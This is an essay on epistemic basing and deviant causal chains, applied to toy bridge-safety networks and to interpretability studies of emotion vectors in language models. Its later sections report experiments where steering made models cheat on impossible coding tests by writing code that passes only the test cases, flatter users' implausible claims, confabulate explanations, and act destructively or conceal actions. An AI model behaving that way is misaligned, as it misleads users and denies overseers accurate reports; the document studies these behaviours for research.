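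They propose that basing a belief on something is using what one thinks in aiming to know, and that basing it *properly* is doing this competently. The Tortoise accepts the premises but fails to use them. He lacks a competence, which another premise wouldn't give him, so there is no regress. The account is also easier to apply to young children, who can do something well without being able to think about how they do it.

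However, the account depends on what "using" a thought means. Someone who wonders whether they can make themselves sweat might dwell on how hot the room is until they become so excited that they sweat, and then know that they are sweating. They have used a thought in coming to know this, but they don't base their belief that they are sweating on the heat. Miracchi Titus and Carter can reply that this person uses the act of thinking, whereas basing uses the content of the thought. Miracchi Titus and Carter draw this distinction themselves when they note that reasoning about one's own implicit biases is different from basing beliefs on them. But to apply it, we have to know when a thinker is using the content of a thought as a reason, which is very close to the original question.

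They would probably deny that this is a defect. We can explain what a thermostat is by saying that it regulates temperature, without mentioning its electronics, and they think we can likewise explain basing in terms that already involve a thinker's perspective. This is fair, but they also admit that the further we get from good reasoning, the less clear it is whether a case involves basing at all. Their example is someone who believes there is a pink elephant down the hall as a result of seeing that it is sunny outside. The account is therefore least helpful about bad and bizarre transitions between beliefs, which are the ones a theory of deviance most needs to classify.

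### Taking without causing

If it is hard to say how the taking must cause a belief, we might drop the requirement that it cause anything. Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, holds that we are active in belief and inference only in the sense that we believe things for reasons. As Blake-Turner explains the view, to believe p on the basis of q is to believe p and to believe that q is evidence for p. On this view, believing for a reason does not require causation, although acting for a reason does.

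On Setiya's view there are no deviant chains between reasons and beliefs, because basing doesn't involve a chain. Plantinga doesn't think Sylvia's presence is evidence that his leg is sore, so it isn't his basis for believing that it is. But the man at the party thinks the heat is evidence that he is sweating, so the view gives the same doubtful result as Ye's.

Chun, who could recognise the fuel gauge as evidence of a long drive without relying on it, is one counterexample. Turri gives another, against any theory on which judging something to be good evidence is enough to make it one's reason. Martin believes that there is a lot of water beneath the surface of Mars, and he is certain that conditions suitable for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges that each is good evidence for life elsewhere. But he is exhausted after months of looking for an academic job, and he neglects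 his judgment about the water and bases his belief in life elsewhere only on the abundance of suitable conditions.

A defender of such a theory might say that to neglect the judgment, Martin must have forgotten or rejected it. Turri replies that Martin has done neither, and that the judgment just doesn't affect him. Martin is like Michael Stocker's jaded politician, who still thinks it would be good to help suffering people far away but no longer feels moved to do so. Most philosophers accept that a moral belief can fail to motivate someone, so it would be surprising if a belief about evidence could never fail in a similar way.

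Another of Turri's examples suggests that requiring this pair of beliefs can also get the direction of basing wrong. Mallory believes Q because of something she observed. She also believes that Q is true if and only if P is, so she infers P. Turri uses this case against a different theory, but Mallory could easily go on to think that P is evidence for Q, since she believes that neither is true without the other. She would then have the pair of beliefs that Setiya requires for basing Q on P, although she inferred P from Q.

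### Settling one's reasons by giving them

Leite objects to causal theories by appealing to how people justify their beliefs. Suppose someone considers the evidence for a claim, finds some of it decisive, and sincerely says that this is why they believe it. Leite argues that they normally settle what their reasons are by saying so, much as a sincere statement of intention normally settles what someone intends. If causes always determined a person's reasons, the statement would be only a guess about their own psychology. If someone then showed that the stated reasons were bad, the person could answer that their real reasons might be different and perhaps better, which would seem a strange way to avoid criticism.

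Leite allows exceptions for irrationality, anxiety, exhaustion and the like, so Martin isn't a clear counterexample. People who rationalise are a bigger problem. Blake-Turner mentions an older argument that we need causation to distinguish the reason a person actually relies on from the more respectable one they cite. If we ask the juror who trusts her coin why she thinks the defendant is guilty, she may sincerely mention the fingerprints. Perhaps in doing so she comes to base her belief on them. But if she would keep her belief on learning that the fingerprints were someone else's, and drop it on learning that the coin had really come up tails, it is hard to accept that the fingerprints are now her reason. Leite's argument may show that people become answerable for the reasons they give, but their beliefs could still have a different basis.

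### A representation that guides

Neta (2015), in *Basing is Conjuring*, describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs with that look are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede points at the dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two independent reasons to believe that it is one, and a theory of basing has to explain what would make either of them a reason for which she believes it.

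In later work that Blake-Turner summarises, Neta appeals to a special kind of representation. For example, So-Hyun would represent Adede's remark as justifying her belief, and this representation would make it the case that the remark guides her. She couldn't have such a representation without manifesting a disposition to let the remark guide her. Unlike Setiya, Neta can therefore respond to Martin's case by saying that a judgment with no influence on Martin isn't a representation of this kind. Neta's view leaves open whether each case of basing also involves a causal relation between the reason and the belief.

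Neta also rejects Setiya's claim that believing for a reason has nothing to do with causation. Neta argues that to have the concept of evidence, a person must be able to move causally from some mental states to others. Blake-Turner points out that this concerns a general ability. Someone might need that ability to believe anything for a reason, even if particular reasons didn't have to cause particular beliefs.

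It may again seem too demanding to require that young children represent a reason as justifying a belief. Neta suggests that any creature that can believe for reasons can represent them this way, at least without using concepts. That may be true, but it is hard to know what evidence would show that a toddler or a dog lacked such a representation.

Miracchi Titus and Carter argue that a widget could satisfy this account too, by producing a belief whenever the thinker has both the reason and the representation. Neta could answer that the reason wouldn't *guide* the thinker then, so the special representation would be absent. This rules out widgets, but only by assuming we can already tell whether a reason guides someone or merely affects them.

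## Which routes from evidence to output in a neural network would count as deviant?

Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind, so applying them to a neural network requires counterparts for reasons, beliefs, and the causal chains between them. The counterpart of a reason is represented evidence, which is information that bears on a question and that the network encodes. For example, a network might encode the presence of cracks in a bridge through an internal state that occurs only when a report describes them. The counterpart of a belief is a settled answer, which is a state that determines the network's output, such as "the bridge is unsafe", and would still do so if someone reworded the question. The counterpart of the causal chain is the computation that leads from the evidence to the answer.

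None of these is easy to find in a real network. Researchers often show that a network encodes something by training a simple classifier to detect it in the activations, but information can be detectable without being used. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires search and backtracking. They could tell from its activations whether its reasoning was on the right track, but steering the model along the directions that carried this information did not consistently improve the reasoning. Evidence that a network represents is therefore only a possible reason for its output, as the trial evidence was only a possible reason for the verdict of the juror who trusted her coin.

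Intermediate steps are also hard to isolate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines questions that take two steps. In one example, the first step is to identify the main character of *The Lion King* as Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question into the full question flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did. The 12 neurons seem to carry something like an intermediate conclusion. But part of the effect came from disrupting the final answer, and the paper doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate conclusion.

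Some outputs may not reflect a settled answer. *From Evidence to Belief* found that models respond inconsistently when the evidence in the prompt conflicts. A model that does this may have nothing that corresponds to a belief.

### Three toy networks

We can avoid these difficulties by making up networks whose workings we know completely. The three below judge whether a bridge is unsafe and are far simpler than any language model. Let $e$ be 1 if a report describes cracks in the bridge and 0 if it doesn't. Each network outputs a number $y$, and a positive $y$ means "unsafe".

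- **Network A** copies the evidence into an internal unit $h$ and computes its answer from that: $h = e$ and $y = 2h - 1$.
- **Network B** has an alarm unit $a$, which turns on for cracks but also for any frightening word, marked by $f$: $a = \max(e, f)$ and $y = 2a - 1$.
- **Network C** has a state $s$, which is 1 if the network encodes that cracks support the answer "unsafe" and 0 if it doesn't: $y = 2es - 1$.

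| Cracks ($e$) | Frightening word ($f$) | Support encoded ($s$) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The three networks give the same answers as long as the reports contain no frightening words and $s$ is 1. Removing the cracks changes the answer in all three, so a researcher who varied only the evidence would find no difference between them. All three would also pass a dispositional test like Evans's, at least in the rough form that Bondy (2017) uses in *Epistemic basing relation*.

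Suppose a report on a structurally sound bridge mentions that the road across it leads to the site of a massacre. Only B classifies the bridge as unsafe. If we set $s$ to 0, only C stops responding to cracks. This second test requires more caution than the first because it changes the network's internal state instead of the report. As Liu and Chen warn in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

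### Direct causes

McCain's verdicts depend on which variables we include. In A, $h$ comes between the cracks and the answer, so if we include it, $e$ is not a direct cause of the answer. This matters little here, because $h$ carries exactly the same information as $e$ and could itself count as the represented evidence. But a real network will nearly always have another state in between, which is the difficulty Flowerree raised about seemings.

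In B, whether the cracks are a basis for the answer depends on which variables we include in the model. If we include the alarm unit, the cracks affect the answer only through it, so they are not a basis. The alarm unit then has the same role as nervousness in the Sylvia case. If we leave it out, the network becomes $y = 2\max(e, f) - 1$. Changing $e$ while holding $f$ at 0 changes the answer, so the cracks are a direct and actual cause of it. McCain's rule would include the alarm unit if it is like an emotion and omit it if it is only a step in the arithmetic.

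McCain's account gives a stranger result for C. The cracks are a direct and actual cause of C's answer, so they meet his general definition of a basis. But his third condition, for doxastic justification, sets the other direct causes to 0, and C calls the bridge safe when $s$ is 0. C therefore fails this condition unless we count $s$ as one of its reasons, whereas B passes if we have left out its alarm unit. B's answer would then be better justified than C's, although only B would have given the same answer because of a massacre. McCain can avoid this result by counting $s$ as a reason, but he leaves open whether such recognition of support is one.

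### Manifested abilities

A and C have stable features that turn evidence of cracks into the answer "unsafe", so they pass Turri's test for systems, which the burning coffee machine failed. B has such a feature too, and nothing malfunctions when cracks set off its alarm unit. The unit's oversensitivity doesn't disqualify B either, since Turri counts fallacious habits as cognitive traits. On the account as he states it, the cracks seem to be the basis for B's answer.

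If a trait has to be a tendency to treat one thing as a sign of another, we get the opposite verdict, because B responds to cracks in just the way it responds to the word "massacre". Wedgwood's view also counts against B, since B is disposed to respond to anything alarming, not specifically to what makes its answer rational.

Jewell's appeal to function makes the verdict depend on B's history. Suppose B was trained only on reports without frightening words. Training would have kept the alarm unit because it turned on for cracks, so we could say that its function is to detect cracks and that it misfires on "massacre". If frightening words had usually accompanied unsafe bridges in training, its function might instead be to detect frightening reports. The equations are the same in both histories, so we couldn't decide between the verdicts by studying only the finished network.

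### Taking the evidence to support the answer

Ye requires the evidence to cause the answer *because* the network takes it to support that answer. Only C has a separate state that could play this role. A's weights make it respond to cracks, but nothing in A represents cracks as supporting "unsafe". Ye allows beliefs about support to be implicit, so A's weights might count as such a belief. But we would then need some way to deny that B's weights count as one too, since they also lead from cracks to "unsafe".

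C has a less obvious problem. Swapping $e$ and $s$ leaves its equation unchanged, so we can't tell from it which is the triggering cause and which is the structuring cause. We could also describe $s$ as a second premise, "if there are cracks, the bridge is unsafe". Ye can appeal to timing, because $s$ may have been in place before the report arrived and triggered the answer. But in a language model, the evidence and the claim about what it supports could arrive in the same prompt.

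We can also combine B's alarm with C's state $s$, so that $a = \max(es, f)$ and $y = 2a - 1$. In this network, cracks set off the alarm only because $s$ is 1, which seems to satisfy Ye's definition. But a frightening word still sets off the same alarm and produces the same answer. The network resembles the man who panics and sweats at a party because he believes hot rooms make him sweat.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a related idea to define what an AI agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues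 say Louis didn't intend this, because he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle.

This explanation works only if Louis doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle. If he had recognised his uncle just before losing control, he would have known that running over the pedestrian would kill his uncle, but the crash would still have been an accident. The definition assumes that the agent has chosen an action, but nerves can move someone's hands without any choice, as in Davidson's example of the climber. Adding the agent's own view of the situation therefore excludes only some deviant chains, which was also the problem with Ye's account.

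### Alarm or crude category?

| Account | Are the cracks A's basis? | Are the cracks B's basis? | Are the cracks C's basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Yes, if $h$ counts as the evidence or we leave it out | Only if we leave out the alarm unit | Yes, though justification may require counting $s$ as a reason |
| Manifested ability | Yes | Yes on Turri's definition, no on narrower ones | Yes |
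| Taking | Only if fixed weights can amount to taking | Probably not | Yes, if $s$ structures the link and isn't a premise |

The disagreement over B is partly about what to call the alarm unit $a$. If we relabel it "signs of danger", B looks more like a smoke detector that also responds to burnt toast. The cracks are then the basis of B's answer, and its fault is using too crude a category.

B's route is deviant because its alarm unit responds to a massacre as well as to cracks, and a massacre has no bearing on whether a bridge is safe. Once $a$ is 1, the rest of the network can't distinguish the two, but this loss of information isn't enough to make the route deviant, since every category loses information. A unit for structural damage might respond to both cracks and rust, and we wouldn't call the route through it deviant, because rust is relevant to the bridge's safety. If this explanation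 is right, whether the route is deviant depends on what the inputs mean as well as on how the network processes them.

It may also depend on what else the unit does. If turning on $a$ also made the network give gloomier answers about restaurants, "alarm" would be the better description. Emotion-like states in real models might have such effects, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Shortcuts, memorised answers and misreports

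People might confuse deviance with some other ways an answer can go wrong. We can write simple versions of three of them using the same kind of equation.

| | Network | Do the cracks affect the answer? | Likely basis of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | $y = 2f - 1$ | No | The frightening word |
| Memorised answer | $y = 2m - 1$, where $m$ marks a bridge on a stored list of unsafe bridges | No | Nothing about the bridge's condition in the report |
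| Misreport | $y = 2e - 1$, with an explanation that mentions only the frightening word | Yes | The cracks |

A shortcut relies on a poor reason, as the juror relies on her coin. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example from older models. "I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed", but "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", which would make the crying the cause of the happiness. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were correct about 90 percent of the time when the second sentence followed, and less than 10 percent of the time when it didn't, because their answer was nearly always that it followed. Zhou and colleagues compare this with an earlier model's tendency to treat a sentence as implying anything made up of the same words.

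They also trained simple classifiers on Llama 2's final-layer activations for the original sentences, and these distinguished the types of sentence better than a baseline that used only which words appeared. Llama 2 therefore seems to have encoded a relevant difference that had little effect on its answers. That information would be idle, rather than affecting the answers by a deviant route. The evidence for a shortcut is weaker. Every pair of sentences had nearly the same words, so the models might have been responding to this overlap, or they might have been inclined to say "it follows" whatever the sentences were.

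Written reasoning offers a clearer case. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given correct working with a wrong final answer followed the wrong answer in 63 percent of trials. But a shortcut may not be the only route a model uses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues in which models used a shortcut and a step-by-step solution in parallel, and the two converged in later layers.

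When a model gives a memorised answer, the evidence in the prompt has no effect on it. The nearest human case is a belief whose source the person has forgotten, like the one about tigers. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, allows that such a belief may still have a basis, because the person once reasoned from the forgotten reason or could become aware of it again. A model may have been trained on good evidence about a bridge, but it is unclear whether it could ever recover that evidence and not just the conclusion.

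Evidence can also trigger a memorised answer. Suppose a report describes the cracks so precisely that a model identifies the bridge and recalls that engineers condemned it. The cracks caused the answer only by revealing which bridge it is, and an equally distinctive description of the paintwork would have done the same. The basis of the answer is the recalled fact, so this is a good candidate for a deviant route. It resembles the case of the late walker, whose fall gave him a view of the birds.

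A misreport concerns what the model says about its answer, and the answer itself may be well based. People with certain brain lesions sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* suggests that language models do something similar, and notes that Nisbett and Wilson found in 1977 that healthy people confabulate too. A false explanation given after an answer can't change how the network reached it. (Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer is different, because it can be one of the causes of the answer.)

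### Do faulty explanations show that models lack bases?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues against basing relations in language models using experiments run mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. The model looked at measurements of a computer system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change to make and saw the result. In one task it changed how a compiler translated small programs to make them run faster, and in the other it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier.

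| Task | The change improved the result | The measurements matched the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one example from the compiler task, the model recommended vectorisation, which makes a processor handle several numbers at once. It predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program sped up slightly, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the training task, the model's diagnosis that a change of optimiser had made training unstable was correct, but its remedy made the classifier worse. The paper concludes that the model did not act *because of* a correct explanation in either case.

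These results don't support the conclusion, because the explanation score tests claims about compilers and training runs, not about why the model chose its action. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold because they think antibiotics kill viruses acts on that belief, even if they recover. A doctor can also choose a treatment on the basis of a correct diagnosis and find that it doesn't work. The model could have recommended vectorisation on the basis of its hypothesis about cache misses, even though that hypothesis was false.

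A more relevant experiment would change the hypothesis in the model's written explanation, replacing "cache misses" with some other problem, and then let the model choose what to do. If it still chose vectorisation whichever problem was substituted, that would be some evidence that the explanation wasn't the basis for its choice. The paper doesn't report such a test.

The paper also argues from experiments that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. The average rate of successful actions was 33 percent with five rounds of history and 20 percent with ten. The paper argues that more feedback should have helped if the outputs were based on accumulated evidence. But the results varied greatly between programs, and success on one rose from 0 to 40 percent. People also sometimes do worse with more information. If the longer history did change the model's choices, it was at least one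 of their causes, and the model may have based its choices on the history but used it badly.

The paper suggests that the model based its choices in the compiler experiments on general rules from its training data, such as the rule that nested loops with small bodies benefit from unrolling. If so, the model had a reason for its choices but gave a different one. The experiments still show that a coherent explanation of a system can be wrong even when the recommended action works.

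### Can a pattern of activations be a basis?

Moore's argument threatens the whole comparison more directly. He argues that a belief can't be based on brain processing, even when the brain is working normally. If he is right, it may seem that an answer can't be based on activations either. He gives four reasons:

1. Reasons are about things and stand in logical relations to conclusions, whereas sodium ions and firing neurons, described physically, do neither.
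2. People can usually become aware of their reasons by reflection, but reflection doesn't reveal which neurons caused a belief.
3. People can revise their reasons, but they can't directly alter how their neurons fire.
4. Beliefs caused by tumours, drugs or tarot cards are badly based because something other than a justifying reason caused them, and the same is true of beliefs caused by brain processing.

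However, he allows that reasons can be bases even if they are realised in brain processes, depend on them or are identical with them, as long as they cause the belief *in virtue of* being reasonable. He is arguing against the view that brain processes are bases simply as physical processes. The corresponding claim about networks would be that the number 1 in unit $h$ can't be a basis simply as a number. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the evidence of cracks that this number encodes can be one.

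The fourth reason therefore adds little here. A tumour bypasses a person's reasons, but activations might carry a network's reasons, so we are left with our original question of whether a given pattern of activations is more like the tumour or more like a reason.

Moore's condition also applies clearly to network B. Moore says seeing Sylvia causes the belief about pain in virtue of being rattling, so the belief isn't based on it. The cracks likewise cause B's answer in virtue of being alarming, and we can check this by substituting something equally alarming that has no bearing on the bridge. But the condition is hard to apply in general, as A and C show. Their units respond to numbers, just as neurons respond to voltages, and Moore doesn't explain how reasonableness makes a causal difference through either. Any explanation that worked for neurons might also work for activations, unless it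 relied on something only minds have.

He does mention several such features, including consciousness and the fact that inferring is something a person does. Someone who thinks that basing requires these features and that models lack them can deny that a model's answers are ever based on anything. They would probably also deny that models have beliefs, so their argument would not be specifically about basing.

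A language model may not meet the requirement of access. In one of Moore's examples, Jan has never considered why she believes that chairs are sturdy. When someone asks, she thinks about it and realises that it is because they are made of hard materials such as wood and metal. A language model can answer the same question about its own outputs, but its reply might come from general knowledge about chairs instead of from whatever produced the first answer. The same could be true of Jan, as the research on confabulation suggests. Moore confines his argument to beliefs based on other beliefs and allows that externalists, who don't require this kind of access, may recognise other forms of basing. For them, a model's inability to identify its own reasons would not show that it had none.

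## Can emotion-like states inside a model carry evidence to its answers?

The name "alarm unit" would fit Network B's unit better if the unit affected more than judgments about bridges. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe states with broader effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Strengthening or weakening these states changes which activities the model prefers, how often it cheats on programming tasks and how readily it agrees with users. The states are plausible candidates for a counterpart to the nervousness in Plantinga's Sylvia case.

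Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" to mean that the model behaves somewhat as people do under the influence of an emotion, because of internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly judges that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. For questions about deviance, the states only need to exist and affect the model's output.

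### Finding a direction for fear

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions to get a raw vector $u_e$ for each emotion $e$.

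A vector made this way may also pick up things that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this problem, the researchers recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ along which these varied, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions:

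$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

This removes only what also varies in neutral text. Frightened characters are usually in danger, so the "afraid" vector might represent danger as much as fear.

One test varied how much Tylenol a user claimed to have taken for back pain. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. Only the number changed, so frightening vocabulary can't explain this. In another version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the vector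 seems to reflect the danger rather than the user's mood.

Other researchers have found similar vectors in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with only pre-training. The main axis along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. A second axis, for arousal or intensity, replicated less reliably. Hollowell recovered it only with the full list of emotions and in later layers, and van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended heavily on which model had written the stories. Both replications examined how the vectors are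 arranged, but did not test whether they affect what a model writes.

### Preferences and cheating

To test for effects on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues made a list of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

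They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. (In chess, a player rated 212 points higher can expect about 77 percent of the points.) Across 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how closely each vector had tracked preference before steering. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But assessing an activity as harmful may still both activate "hostile" and separately lower the model's preference for it.

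The coding experiment used seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The table shows roughly how often the model cheated when the researchers subtracted or added a vector scaled to a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations.

| Vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 5% | 70% |
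| "Calm" | 65% | 10% |

One task required the model to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and without steering it cheated 30 percent of the time. At half the strength used in the table, adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" raised this to 100 percent, while subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In an unsteered run, "desperate" became more active as tests failed and less active once a cheat had passed. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters, but when the researchers added "desperate" on the same task, the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

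Effects like these may not generalise to every model. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that emotion steering affected small models' choices, but the effects varied with the model and the task and were sometimes the opposite of what one would expect of people.

### Agreeing with the user

A failed test is evidence that a task can't be done as set, but a model's cheating in response is an action rather than an assertion. Sycophancy is closer to belief, because a sycophantic model endorses claims, or fails to challenge them, to please the user.

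Sofroniew and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true, such as that a dead grandfather is communicating by flickering the lights. The model was rarely egregiously sycophantic, but it sometimes encouraged such claims or failed to push back clearly. The "loving" vector was most active in the supportive parts of its replies and less active where it gently disagreed. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made the model harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

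In one scenario, a user claims to have painted a flood six months before it happened and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model attributed this to coincidence, asked how many paintings had not come true and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear their gift and to paint with intention. With "loving" subtracted, it asked for much the same proof as it had without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

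Adding "loving" changed more than the tone, since the reply no longer mentioned the failed predictions or the test. But the model's settled answer may not have changed. If asked neutrally, it might still have denied that paintings can predict floods. Asking both the original question and a neutral one under the same steering would help show whether the steering changed the settled answer or only what the model said in reply to the original question.

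Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. They steered three open-weight models, chiefly Llama 3.1-8B, along two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal. On political questions, the unsteered model agreed with the user 78 percent of the time. Lowering arousal reduced this to 61 percent and raising it increased it to 84 percent, while lowering valence reduced it to 47 percent. On philosophical questions, steering arousal kept agreement between 65 and 71 percent, close to the baseline of 69 percent. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

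These results don't fit neatly with those for Sonnet 4.5, where adding "calm", a low-arousal state, made the model *more* sycophantic. The results don't directly contradict each other, since calm is also pleasant and the models and tests differ. But we can't assume that an emotion word refers to the same influence in every model.

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works partly by making particular words more likely, which they call lexical mediation. Their main evidence concerns refusals, which often begin with "I can't". When they froze the model's scores for 21 words typical of refusing or complying, the refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 26 percent without steering, and from 90 to 44 percent with arousal lowered. Refusals clearly depend on these words, but the result doesn't show that steering works only through them, because steering still changed the refusal rate by 18 percentage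 points with the scores frozen, compared with 3.5 otherwise. The frozen scores may also have already reflected the steering. If something similar explains sycophancy, an emotion vector could make "yes" more likely without affecting how the model assesses the claim, much as Diana's trembling finger sends her email.

### Holding the emotion still

Steering shows that an emotion vector can change an output, but not that evidence normally affects the output through that vector. A drug that frightens people might make them overestimate how dangerous a dose of Tylenol is, but that wouldn't show that people usually judge doses by how frightened they feel.

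A better experiment would present the evidence and stop the vector from responding to it:

1. Tell the model that someone took 1,000 mg, ask whether the dose is dangerous, and record both the probability of "yes" and the activity of the "afraid" vector.
2. Do the same with 8,000 mg.
3. Repeat the 8,000 mg run with the vector held at its value from the 1,000 mg run.

If $v$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and $c$ is its activity in the first run, step 3 replaces the activations $h$ with

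$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot v)\,v$$

This equation cancels whatever change the dose made along $v$ and changes nothing else, whereas steering adds a fixed amount. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 5 percent in the first run and 95 percent in the second. If it stays at 95 percent in the third, the evidence can affect the answer without the vector. If it falls to 5 percent, the evidence depends on the vector for its effect. A result in between would suggest that the vector carries part of the effect.

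Holding "afraid" fixed might achieve little if "terrified" and "panicked" carry the same information, so the experimenters should also try holding the whole group fixed. They should do the same with random directions, in case any such interference disrupts the answer. They can't simply intervene at the token where the vector is most active, because Hollowell searched a large collection of text and found that 52.6 percent of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark or something similarly uninformative. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the direction for valence changes between layers, so the experimenters also shouldn't assume that one vector works at every layer.

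None of the steering experiments above holds a vector fixed in this way, but researchers already have similar tools. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that switching off a few neurons or attention heads sharply reduced the activity of emotion directions. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) tested whether emotion features were necessary or sufficient for a model to infer an emotion by switching them off and copying them between runs. One would expect an answer about someone's emotions to depend on such features, so the question about Tylenol is more informative because it is about a drug.

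### Conduit, modulator or summary

Even if holding the vector still removed the effect of the dose, we would not know whether the route was deviant. An emotion-like state could play at least three roles:

- As a **conduit**, it passes on the effect of the evidence without regard to what the evidence is about. Anything equally alarming would produce the same answer.
- As a **modulator**, it changes how much the evidence counts, while the evidence reaches the answer by another route.
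- As a **summary**, it registers what the evidence shows, as a person's fear can register danger.

| Test | Conduit | Modulator | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the state at its neutral value | Evidence loses its effect | Evidence has a weaker or stronger effect | Evidence loses its effect |
| Add something alarming but irrelevant | Answer changes | Answer changes only if there is evidence to weigh | Answer stays the same |

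The first test can't distinguish a conduit from a summary, so we also need the second. The Tylenol results are some evidence for a summary, because the vectors responded to danger in a cheerful message. Similarly, when a user asked the model to review an attached contract but hadn't attached one, the "surprised" vector became most active where the model noted that there was no file.

Another result gives some reason to think that emotion-like states could carry information from earlier text to a model's answers. Users said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions during the description of the party. This difference is reasonable because the state of the marriage is relevant to the party, but an irrelevant frightening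 story might also affect how the model represents a dose of Tylenol. Placing such a story before a question about the dose would test this.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion vectors may only approximate a richer representation of the model's situation. The "desperate" vector might track an agent running out of options, because people describe that situation as desperate. Steering with the vector would then act on a proxy for the richer representation. Peiris points out that in Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, vectors for paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive behaviour, although only paranoia is an emotion. Peiris also argues that the model should have sounded desperate if desperation caused the cheating. This argument is less convincing, because desperate people can sound composed.

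If Peiris is right, holding the emotion vector fixed might leave the effect of the evidence largely intact, even though steering with the vector works. The richer representation could also be a good summary of the evidence, since repeated test failures show that an agent's options are running out. Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion vectors are active in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. The check could show that the vectors miss something important, but Peiris accepts that finding the right representation would require interventions.

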